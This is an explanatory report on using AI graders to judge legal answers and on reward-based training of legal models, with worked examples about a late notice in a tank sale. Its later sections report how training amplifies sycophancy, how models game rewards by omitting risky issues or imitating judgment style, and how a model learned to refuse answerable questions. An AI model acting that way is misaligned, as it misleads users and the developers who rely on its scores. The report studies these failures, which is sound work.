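Correlation ignores whether one set of grades is higher than the other throughout. Nagl observes that a correlation of 1 is compatible with every grade being three points too high. Suppose a lawyer and an AI grader mark five scripts on the German scale, where 4 is a pass:

| Script | Lawyer's grade | AI grade | Lawyer's result | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | Fail | Pass |
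| 2 | 3 | 6 | Fail | Pass |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 8 | 11 | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | 12 | 15 | Pass | Pass |

The correlation is exactly 1, but the AI grader marked every script three points too high and so passed both students who should have failed. Its grades can be used as they are to find the best script, but the three points have to be subtracted before the grades are used to decide who passes.

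In LexRubric, Chen and colleagues replaced their usual AI grader with Kimi K2.6. The two graders agreed on which model was better in more than 99% of pairs, but the top model's score fell from 75.2% to 67.8%. A law firm that required a score of 70% would have accepted that model under the usual grader and rejected it under Kimi K2.6.

An AI grader can match reviewers on average and still differ from them on individual answers. BenGER's main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, scored answers an average of only 0.01 points out of 100 below the reviewers, because its generous and harsh errors cancelled out. But its grade for a single answer typically missed the reviewers' average by 2.7 points on the 18-point grade scale. Its kappa for pass or fail was .60. If half of the answers deserved to pass, it would disagree with the reviewers on one answer in five. The reviewers often disagreed with each other too.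 The highest and lowest of their three scores for an answer differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100.

### High marks for failed judgments

In Poland, an AI grader gave high marks to work that the official examiners rejected. The National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership have two hours to analyse a case in writing. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* describes how GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, took the 2025 exam under the same rules as the human candidates. The official committee failed all three judgments the models drafted, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. Nagl reports that the AI grader gave the same judgments 85 to 90 points, although it had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

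The committee failed the judgments for cardinal errors, which are mistakes serious enough to make the whole answer fail. A grader that adds up points has trouble with such errors. A draft judgment can earn points for summarising the facts, listing the parties' arguments and quoting the right provisions, yet contain a mistake that would lead a higher court to overturn it. A memo on the tank dispute could discuss both disputed words perfectly and still make a cardinal error by telling the buyer to wait until day 30 to write a letter.

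Subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct this, because the next judgment might deserve its 85. A rubric could list the cardinal errors in advance and cap the grade when one occurs. Nagl recommends this but notes that nobody has tested whether it would have caught the Polish errors. Three judgments are too few to estimate how often graders fail this way. Even so, in the same researchers' earlier tests on past exams, an AI grader had given satisfactory scores, and the real committee then failed every model.

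### Twenty-six graders and one missing opinion

The Thai study *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI graders reproduce disagreement among examiners. Three trained bar examiners and 26 AI models graded 15 essay answers, all with the same question, reference answer and official grading rules. The examiners agreed well on ten of the answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .75, and a panel of three leading AI models did equally well.

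The other five answered a question about when a company is bound by its director's acts. Some reached the right result but didn't cite the deciding section, which makes an exception for people who dealt with the company in good faith. The grading rules don't cover such answers. Two examiners considered them correct and well reasoned and gave them 6 to 8 points out of 10. The third considered the reasoning unusable without that section and gave them 1 or 2. Both views are defensible, and civil lawyers in particular might hesitate to give much credit for a conclusion that doesn't cite the statute.

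None of the 26 AI graders reproduced the strict examiner's reading. Twenty-two gave scores in or near the range of the two more generous examiners. Three gave scores between that range and the strict examiner's, and one small model came near the strict examiner's range but did not stay in it. The pattern held across companies, model sizes and prices, and models that did better when taking the exam were no more likely to grade like the strict examiner.

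Over all 15 answers, the three leading models reached an alpha of .77 among themselves, against .36 for the examiners. The models agreed more partly because they all left out one of the two legal positions, so their higher alpha doesn't prove that they are more reliable graders. Adding more AI graders to the panel would have made the result look even more certain, but the position would still have been missing.

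Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that the usual way of choosing a grader, picking the model that agrees best with a human panel, makes this worse. If two of three examiners share a view, a grader that shares it will score higher than one that sides with the third, so the selection removes the minority view. The evidence is narrow, since the classification of the 26 models rests on three answers and the minority was one person. Still, it gives developers a reason to keep each examiner's scores separate and check where they disagree before averaging them.

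### Which uses the evidence supports

The risks of using an AI grader depend on how its score is used. Nagl thinks the case is strongest for feedback on practice work. A student told that an answer never discussed whether a text message is "written" can reread the answer and check. Wrong feedback wastes some time, but most students otherwise get very little feedback before the real exam. Overgenerous grades can still mislead them, and nobody has shown that AI feedback improves learning in law.

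It is also reasonable to use AI graders for benchmarks if experts write the rubrics and lawyers check a sample of the grades. Random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of answers, so an AI grader that is unreliable on one memo can still tell a strong model from a weak one. It is much less useful for distinguishing two models that score a point apart, or for deciding what share of answers is good enough to send to a client. The grading method also matters. In JudgmentBench, GPT-5.4 matched the order of quality levels better when it compared answers than when it applied rubrics.

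The case for using AI graders in training is weaker, because in BenGER they did worse on answers written by AI models, the only kind that training produces. On human-written answers, GPT-5.4-mini did well enough to replace three of the five reviewers, under a test that allowed it some tolerance. On model-written answers, it could replace none of them. All six AI graders that Nagl and colleagues tried showed the same drop. These results are uncertain because there were so few reviewers and answers.

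A benchmark also grades existing answers, while training keeps changing a model's answers to raise its score. Nagl describes earlier work on LEXam in which researchers tuned prompts to score well with a strict AI grader, and the prompts ended up fitted to the way that grader scored answers. Answers can also be written to manipulate AI graders. A developer can still use an AI grader in training, but its agreement with lawyers on old answers isn't enough to justify doing so, and lawyers need to keep grading samples of the model's new answers.

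No study supports leaving final decisions to an AI grader. Nagl found no study that validates one for exams that count, and German law requires the examiner to read and evaluate every script personally. European data protection law also restricts decisions with legal effect that are based solely on automated processing. The BenGER paper rules out using its grader for real marks or in legal practice, and Chen and colleagues caution that a high LexRubric score doesn't make a model safe to use unsupervised in high-stakes decisions.

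The same caution applies to answers that will go to a client. Enguehard and colleagues propose that lawyers skip reviewing answers that LeMAJ gives full marks for correctness and a high score for relevance. They estimate that this would save up to half of the review time on Robin AI's contracts. That may be a sensible trade-off for routine questions about a contract's payment terms. But if the grader makes the kind of mistake it made in Poland, the worst answers will be among those the lawyers skip.

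It is safer to use the AI grader as a second reader. Researchers who examined the largest grading differences between GPT-5 and professors on US exams found mistakes by both. The lawyer should settle on a grade before seeing the AI's, because people tend to move towards a grade they have already seen.

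## How are models trained on judged legal answers?

Lawyers can't score answers as fast as a model produces them, so developers train legal models with AI graders, despite weak evidence that these graders can judge AI-written answers. Some developers reward only what a program can check against a court's decision or an exam key. Others have an AI model apply a rubric, or train a reward model on the rubric's scores. Five research systems, four Chinese and one Korean, show how much the choice of reward affects what a model learns.

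Reinforcement learning usually comes after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, often written by a stronger model.

### Comparing answers to the same question

All five systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for reinforcement learning. The policy writes several answers to each question, typically six or eight, and a program compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

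$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Some older methods train another model to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

Suppose the tank buyer had texted the seller on day 40, so that the notice was late whichever day counts as discovery. The policy writes six answers. Two correctly count the days from discovery and conclude that the notice was late. Two reach the same conclusion by counting from delivery, which the clause doesn't mention. The other two conclude that the notice was valid. If the reward is 1 for a correct conclusion and 0 for a wrong one, the four answers with the correct conclusion each have an advantage of +0.71, and the other two each have −1.41. Training therefore makes the policy more likely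 to count from delivery, which is wrong, as well as from discovery.

### Rewarding the right exam answer

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, tried to reduce this problem by adding a small reward for legal reasoning. (This is a different Cai from the lead author of *LexReward*.) They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on Chinese multiple-choice exam questions. A much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, answered the questions first, and the researchers kept its reasoning when its choice matched the answer key. For some questions it got wrong, they gave DeepSeek-V3 the right answer and had it write an explanation. DeepSeek-V3 also filtered the reasoning for quality. This produced about 17,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers used 8,000 questions for reinforcement learning.

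The reward has three parts:

$$R = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{format} + 0.1 \times \text{legal validity}$$

The accuracy score is 1 if the chosen option matches the key and 0 otherwise. The format score is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are inside the required markers. An AI model scores legal validity as 0, 1 or 2 by comparing the reasoning with the reference answer. Its instructions cover criteria such as whether the reasoning moves from the rule to the facts to the conclusion, and whether it cites statutes in the proper form.

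With these weights, the six answers about the tank would score as follows, assuming the AI grader notices the faulty counting and gives the wrong answers no credit for validity.

| Answers | Accuracy | Format | Legal validity | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that say "late", counting from discovery | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | +0.91 |
| Two that say "late", counting from delivery | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.49 |
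| Two that say "valid" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.39 |

The sound reasoning now has the larger advantage, but the faulty reasoning's advantage is still positive. Giving legal validity more weight would help, but it would also make the training depend more on the AI grader being right.

The model's average score on three Chinese legal benchmarks rose from 46.6% to 48.0% after supervised fine-tuning and to 50.4% after reinforcement learning. The ordinary Qwen model twice its size scored 50.6%. Having AI agents review and revise draft answers raised the score to 53.2%, but this happens when the system answers a question, not during training.

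Adding the legal-validity reward made accuracy on the exam questions rise faster and further. But Hua Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the model's answers with reference answers and didn't evaluate its step-by-step reasoning, so the results don't show whether that reasoning improved.

Developers can also choose the order in which a model learns tasks. *LegalOne* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on five tasks of increasing difficulty, beginning with knowledge of statutes. The rewards first encourage short, precise answers and later mildly favour longer legal arguments.

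### Rewarding reasoning that makes the model more confident

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalΔ*, designed a way to reward reasoning without lawyers or an AI grader. They fine-tuned Qwen models on 450 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, then trained them with reinforcement learning on 6,981 questions from Chinese criminal cases and exams. The tasks included predicting the relevant statute, the charge and the length of the sentence.

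The method measures how strongly the model favours its answer in two situations, with its written reasoning and without it. The difference between the two scores is $\Delta Q$, which Dai and colleagues call the information gain. The reward is

$$R = \text{format} + \text{correctness} \times \sigma(0.2 \times \Delta Q)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. If the reasoning makes no difference, $\Delta Q$ is 0 and a correct answer keeps half of its correctness reward. If $\Delta Q$ is 5, it keeps 73%, and if $\Delta Q$ is −5, only 27%. A wrong answer gets nothing from this part of the formula, however much the reasoning increased the model's confidence.

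This discourages reasoning unrelated to the answer, but the formula doesn't check whether the reasoning is legally sound. A made-up statute would receive a higher reward than a careful analysis if it made the model more confident in the right charge.

$\Delta Q$ isn't a pure measure of confidence either, because it uses the raw scores (logits) that the model later converts into probabilities. Adding 5 to the raw score of every possible next word leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if this happened only when the reasoning was present, $\Delta Q$ would rise by 5. Dai and colleagues cite rising raw scores during training as a sign of better reasoning. This is weak evidence because the formula directly rewards that rise.

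Their comparison of different versions of the 14-billion-parameter model is more informative.

| Training | Average over five tasks | Correct sentence lengths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.50 | 42.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 67.55 | 45.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with correctness reward | 70.48 | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with information gain | 73.45 | 67.1% |

Information gain added about three points to the average, and nearly three-quarters of that came from predicting sentence lengths. A correct sentence length is weak evidence of good reasoning, because judges often have discretion within a range. A model could learn which sentence is common for a charge and predict it without weighing the facts. On legal questions outside the training tasks, the whole procedure raised the model's average only from 80.98 to 82.86.

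### Turning court judgments into rubrics

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* uses the court's reasoning as well as the result. Its dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 judgments from Korean district courts in civil and administrative cases. The researchers filtered out cases whose outcome likely depended on a judge's discretion, such as claims for pain and suffering. For each remaining case, Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the facts and arranged the parties' arguments and the court's conclusions in a tree.

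One case concerned a person who was found dead with a rice cake in their mouth. The beneficiaries of an insurance policy had to show that the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Slightly simplified, the tree looks like this:

```
Claim: the insurer must pay 54 million won -> dismissed
  1. The insurer owes the insurance money -> no
     1.1 The death was sudden and fortuitous -> yes
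     1.2 Choking on the rice cake caused the death -> not proved
```

The model being tested sees the facts and the claim, but not the tree, and has to predict the court's order. An AI grader then checks whether the answer mentions each issue and reaches the court's conclusion on it. If there are $N$ issues below the claim, the score out of 10 is

$$5 \times \text{correct order} + 2 \times \frac{\text{issues covered}}{N} + 3 \times \frac{\text{issues covered and correct}}{N}$$

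An answer that dismisses the claim and gets issues 1 and 1.2 right, but never mentions 1.1, scores 5 + 1.33 + 2 = 8.33. An answer that dismisses the claim without any analysis scores 5. An answer that discusses all three issues, but decides that choking was proved and orders the insurer to pay, scores 3. The scheme rewards reasoning, but a correct result with no analysis can score higher than a full analysis with one mistake about the evidence.

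The researchers used this score as the reward for training Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO. They also tested retrieval by giving the untrained model statutes and leading cases found by a search program. In a further test, they gave it the citations from the actual judgment.

| | Final order (out of 5) | Issues covered (out of 2) | Issues correct (out of 3) | Total (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
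| Original model | 1.82 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 4.02 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.61 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 4.81 |
| Keyword search | 1.99 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 4.42 |
| The judgment's own citations | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.24 | 4.63 |

Reinforcement learning produced the highest total score, but nearly all of the gain came from the score for the final order. The two scores for reasoning added up to 2.19 before training and 2.20 afterwards. The trained model mentioned about 54% of the issues, down from 60%, but was right more often about those it mentioned.

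This is surprising because the reward never directly penalises mentioning an issue, and even an answer that gets the issue wrong earns points for coverage. The researchers suggest that a mistake on a smaller issue makes the larger conclusion that depends on it more likely to be wrong. When GPT-4.1 discussed none of the smaller issues, it was right about the larger one 58% of the time. When it discussed some of them and got at least one wrong, it was right only 34% of the time. A model could therefore earn more reward by avoiding issues it might get wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it directly, and difficult cases may cause mistakes on both the smaller and larger issues.

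The lost coverage does more harm when a model advises clients than when it predicts judgments. The tank buyer needs to know that a text message may not count as "written", even if the model is unsure how a court would decide this. A model that learned to leave out such issues would give worse advice, even though it would predict more results correctly.

Retrieval improved all three parts of the score, but probably not by finding the right law, since the keyword search found only about 4% of the judgment's citations in its first ten results. The researchers think that legal text in the prompt may simply have led the model to reason more like a lawyer. They propose combining retrieval with reinforcement learning, which is sensible because only retrieval improved coverage.

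The researchers also trained a version rewarded only for a correct final order. Its total score was 4.31, against 4.77 for the rubric-trained model in this comparison. It also got fewer final orders right, even though it was trained only on those. This is good evidence that rewarding the intermediate issues can help even when the result is what matters, but the researchers ran each kind of training only once.

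A weakness of the experiment is the AI grader that gave the rewards, Gemma-3-27B. Its scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of only about .40 with Korean lawyers' scores, while the lawyers reached .87 among themselves. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had an alpha of .74, for the final test, so the gains don't depend on Gemma's grading alone. But the AI graders generally gave too much credit because they treated similar legal concepts as the same.

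The trees also contain only the issues in the judgment, so a policy gets no reward for a good argument that neither party raised. A district court's conclusion counts as correct even if a higher court later rejected it.

### Learning a reward model from scored answers

Yida Cai and colleagues score a legal answer on its style, legal elements and chain of reasoning, using a different kind of check for each. Legal experts helped develop these criteria, partly by comparing AI answers with reference answers and identifying the errors.

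A program calculates the style score by comparing an answer's legal terms, subjective words, conjunctions, sentence lengths and common phrases with those in 1,000 Chinese court judgments. Sentences in the judgments average about 65 characters, and an answer loses marks if its sentences are typically much shorter or longer. The program doesn't use the question, so an answer about the wrong case could get an excellent style score. Sounding like a judgment is a reasonable goal for a model that drafts judgments, but a letter to the tank buyer should probably have shorter sentences.

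DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores legal elements by how well the answer deals with the parties, facts, statutes and decision. It receives the question but no reference answer. Under its instructions, an answer earns the most credit for giving a statute's name, article number and content together, and loses credit for unsupported material. But the model has no database to look up the article, so it can miss a citation that is detailed but wrong.

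The chain score measures whether the reasoning steps are complete, correct, logically ordered and free of needless repetition. A program checks the steps if the task prescribes them. Otherwise, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judges them.

To make preference pairs, the researchers had five models answer each question and scored their answers on one of the three dimensions. They paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones. Some pairs contained two strong answers with a small difference in score, and others contained a mediocre answer and a much worse one. They then trained a separate reward model for each dimension, using the Bradley-Terry method. A reward model can distinguish between answers that get the same rubric score. This is useful for GRPO, because the model being trained learns nothing from a question if all its answers receive equal rewards.

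The resulting reward models, called LexRM, were good at choosing among answers from the five models. On a set of tasks with checkable results, the answers chosen by the elements model scored 66.3, against 60.3 for the rubric's choices and 49.6 for the average of the five models. But Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, did slightly better at 68.0. On reasoning, LexRM led Skywork by only 50.5 to 50.2. These results don't make a strong case for a special legal reward model. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that existing fine-tuned reward models were less reliable on legal preferences than strong general-purpose language models.

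The researchers then trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B for each dimension, using the pairs for DPO and the reward models for GRPO. They also ran GRPO with simpler rewards, scoring elements and reasoning by whether the results were correct and style by word overlap with a reference text.

| Training | Style (out of 10) | Legal elements | Chain of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.78 | 53.55 |
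| DPO | 5.21 | 58.13 | 54.47 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with simpler reward | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with LexRM | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

DPO started from the original model and gained 2.13, 0.35 and 0.92 over the first row. GRPO with LexRM started from the fine-tuned model and gained 1.22, 6.04 and 0.41 over that model.

The gain on legal elements is the most convincing because the test compares statutes, charges, sentences and calculations with known answers. For instance, the share of correct financial calculations rose from 81.8% to 89.8%. The gain on style is much weaker evidence of better writing because half of the test score measures similarity to judgments, in much the same way as the reward. GPT-4o-mini assigned the other half. LexRM's gain on reasoning, which GPT-4o graded, was small.

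The reasoning results also show that a model rewarded only for the outcome can predict more results correctly while giving a worse account of the law behind them. GRPO with the simpler reward raised the score for the final judgment from 36.1 to 37.6, but the score for finding the right statute fell from 39.4 to 37.9, and the score for identifying the dispute fell from 39.0 to 36.5. LexRM kept the statute score steady at 39.6, but the dispute score still fell.

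### Training an agent to search

An agent that looks up the law can fail because it searches for the wrong thing. In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent to predict the statute, charge and prison term in Chinese criminal cases. It can search statutes, earlier cases, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines, up to ten times per case.

In one example, a defendant borrows the victim's phone and runs off with it. Searching for the elements of fraud doesn't help much, because the hard part is deciding whether the crime was fraud or theft. That depends on what the victim intended when handing over the phone. A better search query would be how to distinguish fraud from theft when someone borrows a phone and runs off with it.

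A reward for the correct charge doesn't show which of ten searches was useful. The researchers therefore had the agent attempt the same case several times and used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, to compare the searches from better and worse attempts. If one attempt got the charge and sentence right and another got only the charge right, the larger model focused on the sentencing searches. It turned the differences into criteria, such as whether a search included the amount of money involved. The researchers kept a criterion only if it also gave higher scores to the better attempts in pairs they had set aside.

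During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-72B scored every search against these criteria. The agent's reward combined the average search score with rewards for correct predictions and valid formatting. After each round of training, the researchers revised the criteria using the improved agent's attempts.

Across two sets of cases, the overall score was 47.2 without training and 58.5 after supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts. Reinforcement learning on outcomes alone raised it to 59.9, a fixed set of search criteria to 60.4, and the revised criteria to 61.5. Most of the improvement came from imitating successful attempts. The final agent named the correct charge in 79% of cases with one defendant and 84% of cases with several, but it got the prison term right in only 22% and 26% of them, respectively.

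These criteria have to predict which attempts will match the court's decision, so they don't rest only on an AI model's opinion of what makes a good search. But like other outcome rewards, they can favor a poor search. If an agent guesses the right sentence after searching poorly, the comparison treats that search as an example to follow.

### What lawyers contributed

Lawyers didn't score or compare the training answers in any of these five systems. They contributed their knowledge earlier, through court judgments and exam keys or by helping with the criteria.

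| System | Lawyers' part in the judging | What produced the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unilaw-R1 | None in the reward | Exam keys, a format check and an AI grader |
| LegalΔ | None in the reward | Court results and exam keys, a format check and the model's own confidence |
| LEGIT | Seven lawyers checked the grading of 44 test answers | Gemma-3-27B, using rubrics that Gemini took from judgments |
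| LexReward | Experts helped develop the criteria | Reward models trained on scores from programs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| LegalEvolver | The researchers studied how experts search | Court results, a format check and criteria that Qwen2.5-72B wrote and applied |

The LEGIT figures show why lawyers can't easily take over the scoring. Two groups of lawyers each judged the same 300 issues, which took 12.78 hours in total, or about 47 judgments an hour. One training step used 32 questions with eight answers each, and a typical case has seven issues, which makes about 1,800 judgments. Lawyers would need about 38 hours for that step, which would cost about $7,100 at the $187 an hour the researchers paid, and training takes many steps.

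Judging preference pairs is a more realistic use of lawyers' time, because a reward model can learn from a fixed set of them. LexReward used only 2,244 pairs for legal elements. At JudgmentBench's median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, one lawyer could judge that many in about 71 hours. Having three lawyers judge each pair would take about 213 hours in total and cost roughly $40,000 at the Korean rate. Longer answers would take more time, but a company that sells legal software could probably afford the cost.

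Lawyers can also write rubrics for AI graders to apply, as they did for Harvey's LAB. Harvey's comparison of its trained model with competing ones can show that training worked, but not how much of the training signal came from lawyers. A law firm considering a model trained on expert judgments should ask whether lawyers judged the answers themselves or only wrote the criteria, and which AI model did the rest of the grading.

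A developer who uses LAB-style rubrics for training would also need to replace the all-or-nothing scoring rule. Suppose each answer from a small model has a 1% chance of meeting every criterion for a task. In a group of eight answers, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 8%. In the other 92% of groups, every answer would score 0, and GRPO would give the model no training signal. Rewarding the share of criteria met would avoid this, but the model could then get most of the reward while repeatedly missing the one risk that mattered to the client.

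## How does a reward model learn its judges' errors?

A reward model learns its judges' mistakes along with their good choices. The harm from a mistake depends largely on whether the other judges make it too. If one lawyer misreads a date, the other lawyers' judgments will usually outweigh the error. But if most of the lawyers like confident answers, the reward model will score confident answers higher, and the model trained on those scores will become more confident whether or not it is right.

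### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Suppose three lawyers compare the same pairs of answers, and each picks the better answer 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

If three lawyers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, and adding more such lawyers would raise that further. But if the lawyers all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many join the panel.

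Random mistakes do limited damage even without a vote. Suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, which gives A a reward 1.39 higher than B's. If a software fault then swaps the two answers in a random fifth of the records, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the comparisons. The reward gap shrinks to 0.75, so training still favours A, but more weakly.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same distinction for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's preferences. Neural networks can often tolerate many random errors in their training labels, but a reward model learns errors that consistently go in one direction. Collecting more comparisons from the same judges doesn't remove these errors.

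Panels of AI graders fall between the two extremes. If $k$ graders' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent graders:

$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of .391 among nine AI graders, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten graders were equivalent to 3.51 independent graders. Using models from different families or varying the prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors.

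### How training enlarges a small preference

Suppose one answer tells the tank buyer, wrongly, that a text message always counts as written notice, so there is nothing more to do. The other explains the doubt about the text and recommends a letter. If judges prefer the confident wrong answer 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward that is higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

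This looks like a small difference. How much it matters depends on the penalty for drifting from the original policy. A standard result gives the policy that best balances the reward against that penalty:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ is the probability that the original policy gives answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is the answer's reward. The number $\beta$ sets how closely the new policy must stay to the original, and a smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its analysis on this formula, but its $\beta$ is the inverse of the $\beta$ used here.

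If the original policy gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and the right one 90%, the odds of a wrong answer are 1 to 9. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies these odds by $e^{0.405/0.1}$, or about 57.7. The new odds are 57.7 to 9, so the trained policy gives the wrong answer about 86% of the time.

| β | Odds of a wrong answer multiplied by | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
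| 0.5 | 2.25 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.7% |

The judges still chose the right answer 40% of the time, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy gives it only 14% of the time. The same arithmetic makes training useful when judges choose the right answer more often than the wrong one. If they had chosen it 60% of the time, wrong answers would have fallen from 10% to about 0.2%.

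When judges share a preference for the wrong answer, majority voting strengthens it. If each of three judges independently has a 60% chance of choosing the wrong answer, their majority chooses it 64.8% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority's choices learns to score the wrong answer 0.61 higher than the right one, compared with 0.41 higher if trained on individual judges' choices. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy trained with the majority's reward model ends up wrong about 98% of the time.

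Training can make confident wrong answers more common even when judges are very strict about some of them. Suppose a tenth of these answers also cite an invented case, and the judges reject those 99% of the time. The average reward for a wrong answer is now slightly below the reward for the careful one (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09), so very gentle training would make wrong answers a little rarer. At $\beta = 0.1$, they still rise to about 85% of answers, because training removes the ones with invented cases and makes the rest more common. Shapira and colleagues prove the general result that the average gap in reward determines the direction of change under gentle training, but the highest-reward answers can reverse it under stronger training.

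Real training only approximates the formula, because reward models learn from limited data and developers stop before the policy reaches its theoretical optimum. Real questions also have far more than two possible answers. The 86% figure illustrates the mechanism and isn't a forecast for any product.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether public reward models give higher rewards to replies that agree with a user's mistakes. They used general-knowledge questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error for each question. Agreement had the higher average reward on 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several new replies per question and kept the one with the highest reward. On the questions where agreement had the higher average reward, choosing from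 more replies made the model agree with the error more often. On the others, it made the model agree less often. Legal clients often state mistaken beliefs ("my text counted as notice, didn't it?"), but the experiment didn't include legal questions.

### Which errors carry over to new questions

Lawyers may judge a few thousand answers, but the trained policy will mostly face questions that no lawyer has judged. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested which of a grader's errors a policy carries over to such questions. In 814 training runs, small models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

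A grader's wrong verdicts on single answers had little effect on how the model answered new questions. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of all possible wrong answers, so there was no pattern for the model to learn. After the model was trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83 to 85% of its wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorised which ones earned a reward. On new questions, the grader accepted 35 to 36% of the model's wrong answers, as expected by chance.

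The model did learn a grader's doubts about a whole kind of question. One strict AI grader accepted an answer only if it judged the answer more than 98% likely to be correct. Among the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but the grader rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of new questions of this kind that it could answer before, including one about the capital of the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it hadn't forgotten the capitals.

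To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set only those 12 verdicts by hand and took the rest from a more lenient set. The model refused to answer 5% of the questions about former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them. The overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem. A majority vote of five AI graders didn't prevent it either, because the graders shared the doubt.

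If this happens in law, a panel that marks down answers about electronic notices could teach a model to avoid the subject altogether after only a handful of judgments. This is an inference from results on trivia questions with small models, but it suggests checking a trained legal model separately on each topic and jurisdiction, since an average score may hide a gap in one of them.

The graders' correct knowledge also carried over poorly to new questions, where even graders that knew the right answers added only about one corrected answer per hundred. Legal skills may carry over more than isolated facts do, because a habit such as checking every condition of a rule applies to many questions.

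### Errors that legal judges may share

The best legal evidence concerns answer length. In JudgmentBench, length accounted for about two-thirds of lawyers' preference for the answers meant to be better. The preferred answers in Huang and colleagues' LegalRewardBench are also longer, averaging 643 in length against 482 for the rejected ones. On tasks such as predicting a court's sentence or judgment, the averages are 648 and 346, though the longer answers may also be more complete.

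Training can then exaggerate the preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that RLHF strongly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. Yue and Vance trained models with a grader that rewarded long answers, and in all eight runs the models also wrote longer answers to new questions. They suggest that the form of an answer carries over easily because it doesn't depend on the question. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces reward models' biases involving fluency and similar features of style to patterns in their training data. These experiments weren't about law, so the evidence that lawyers favour length and the evidence that training amplifies such a preference come from separate studies.

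The effect of raters' preference for confidence on legal models is only inferred. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate one full of qualifications. It relies on earlier work rather than new data, and it doesn't discuss lawyers. Lawyers might prefer the qualified answer, since their profession trains them to qualify what they say. A panel of cautious lawyers could teach a model to bury the advice to send a letter under a page of reservations.

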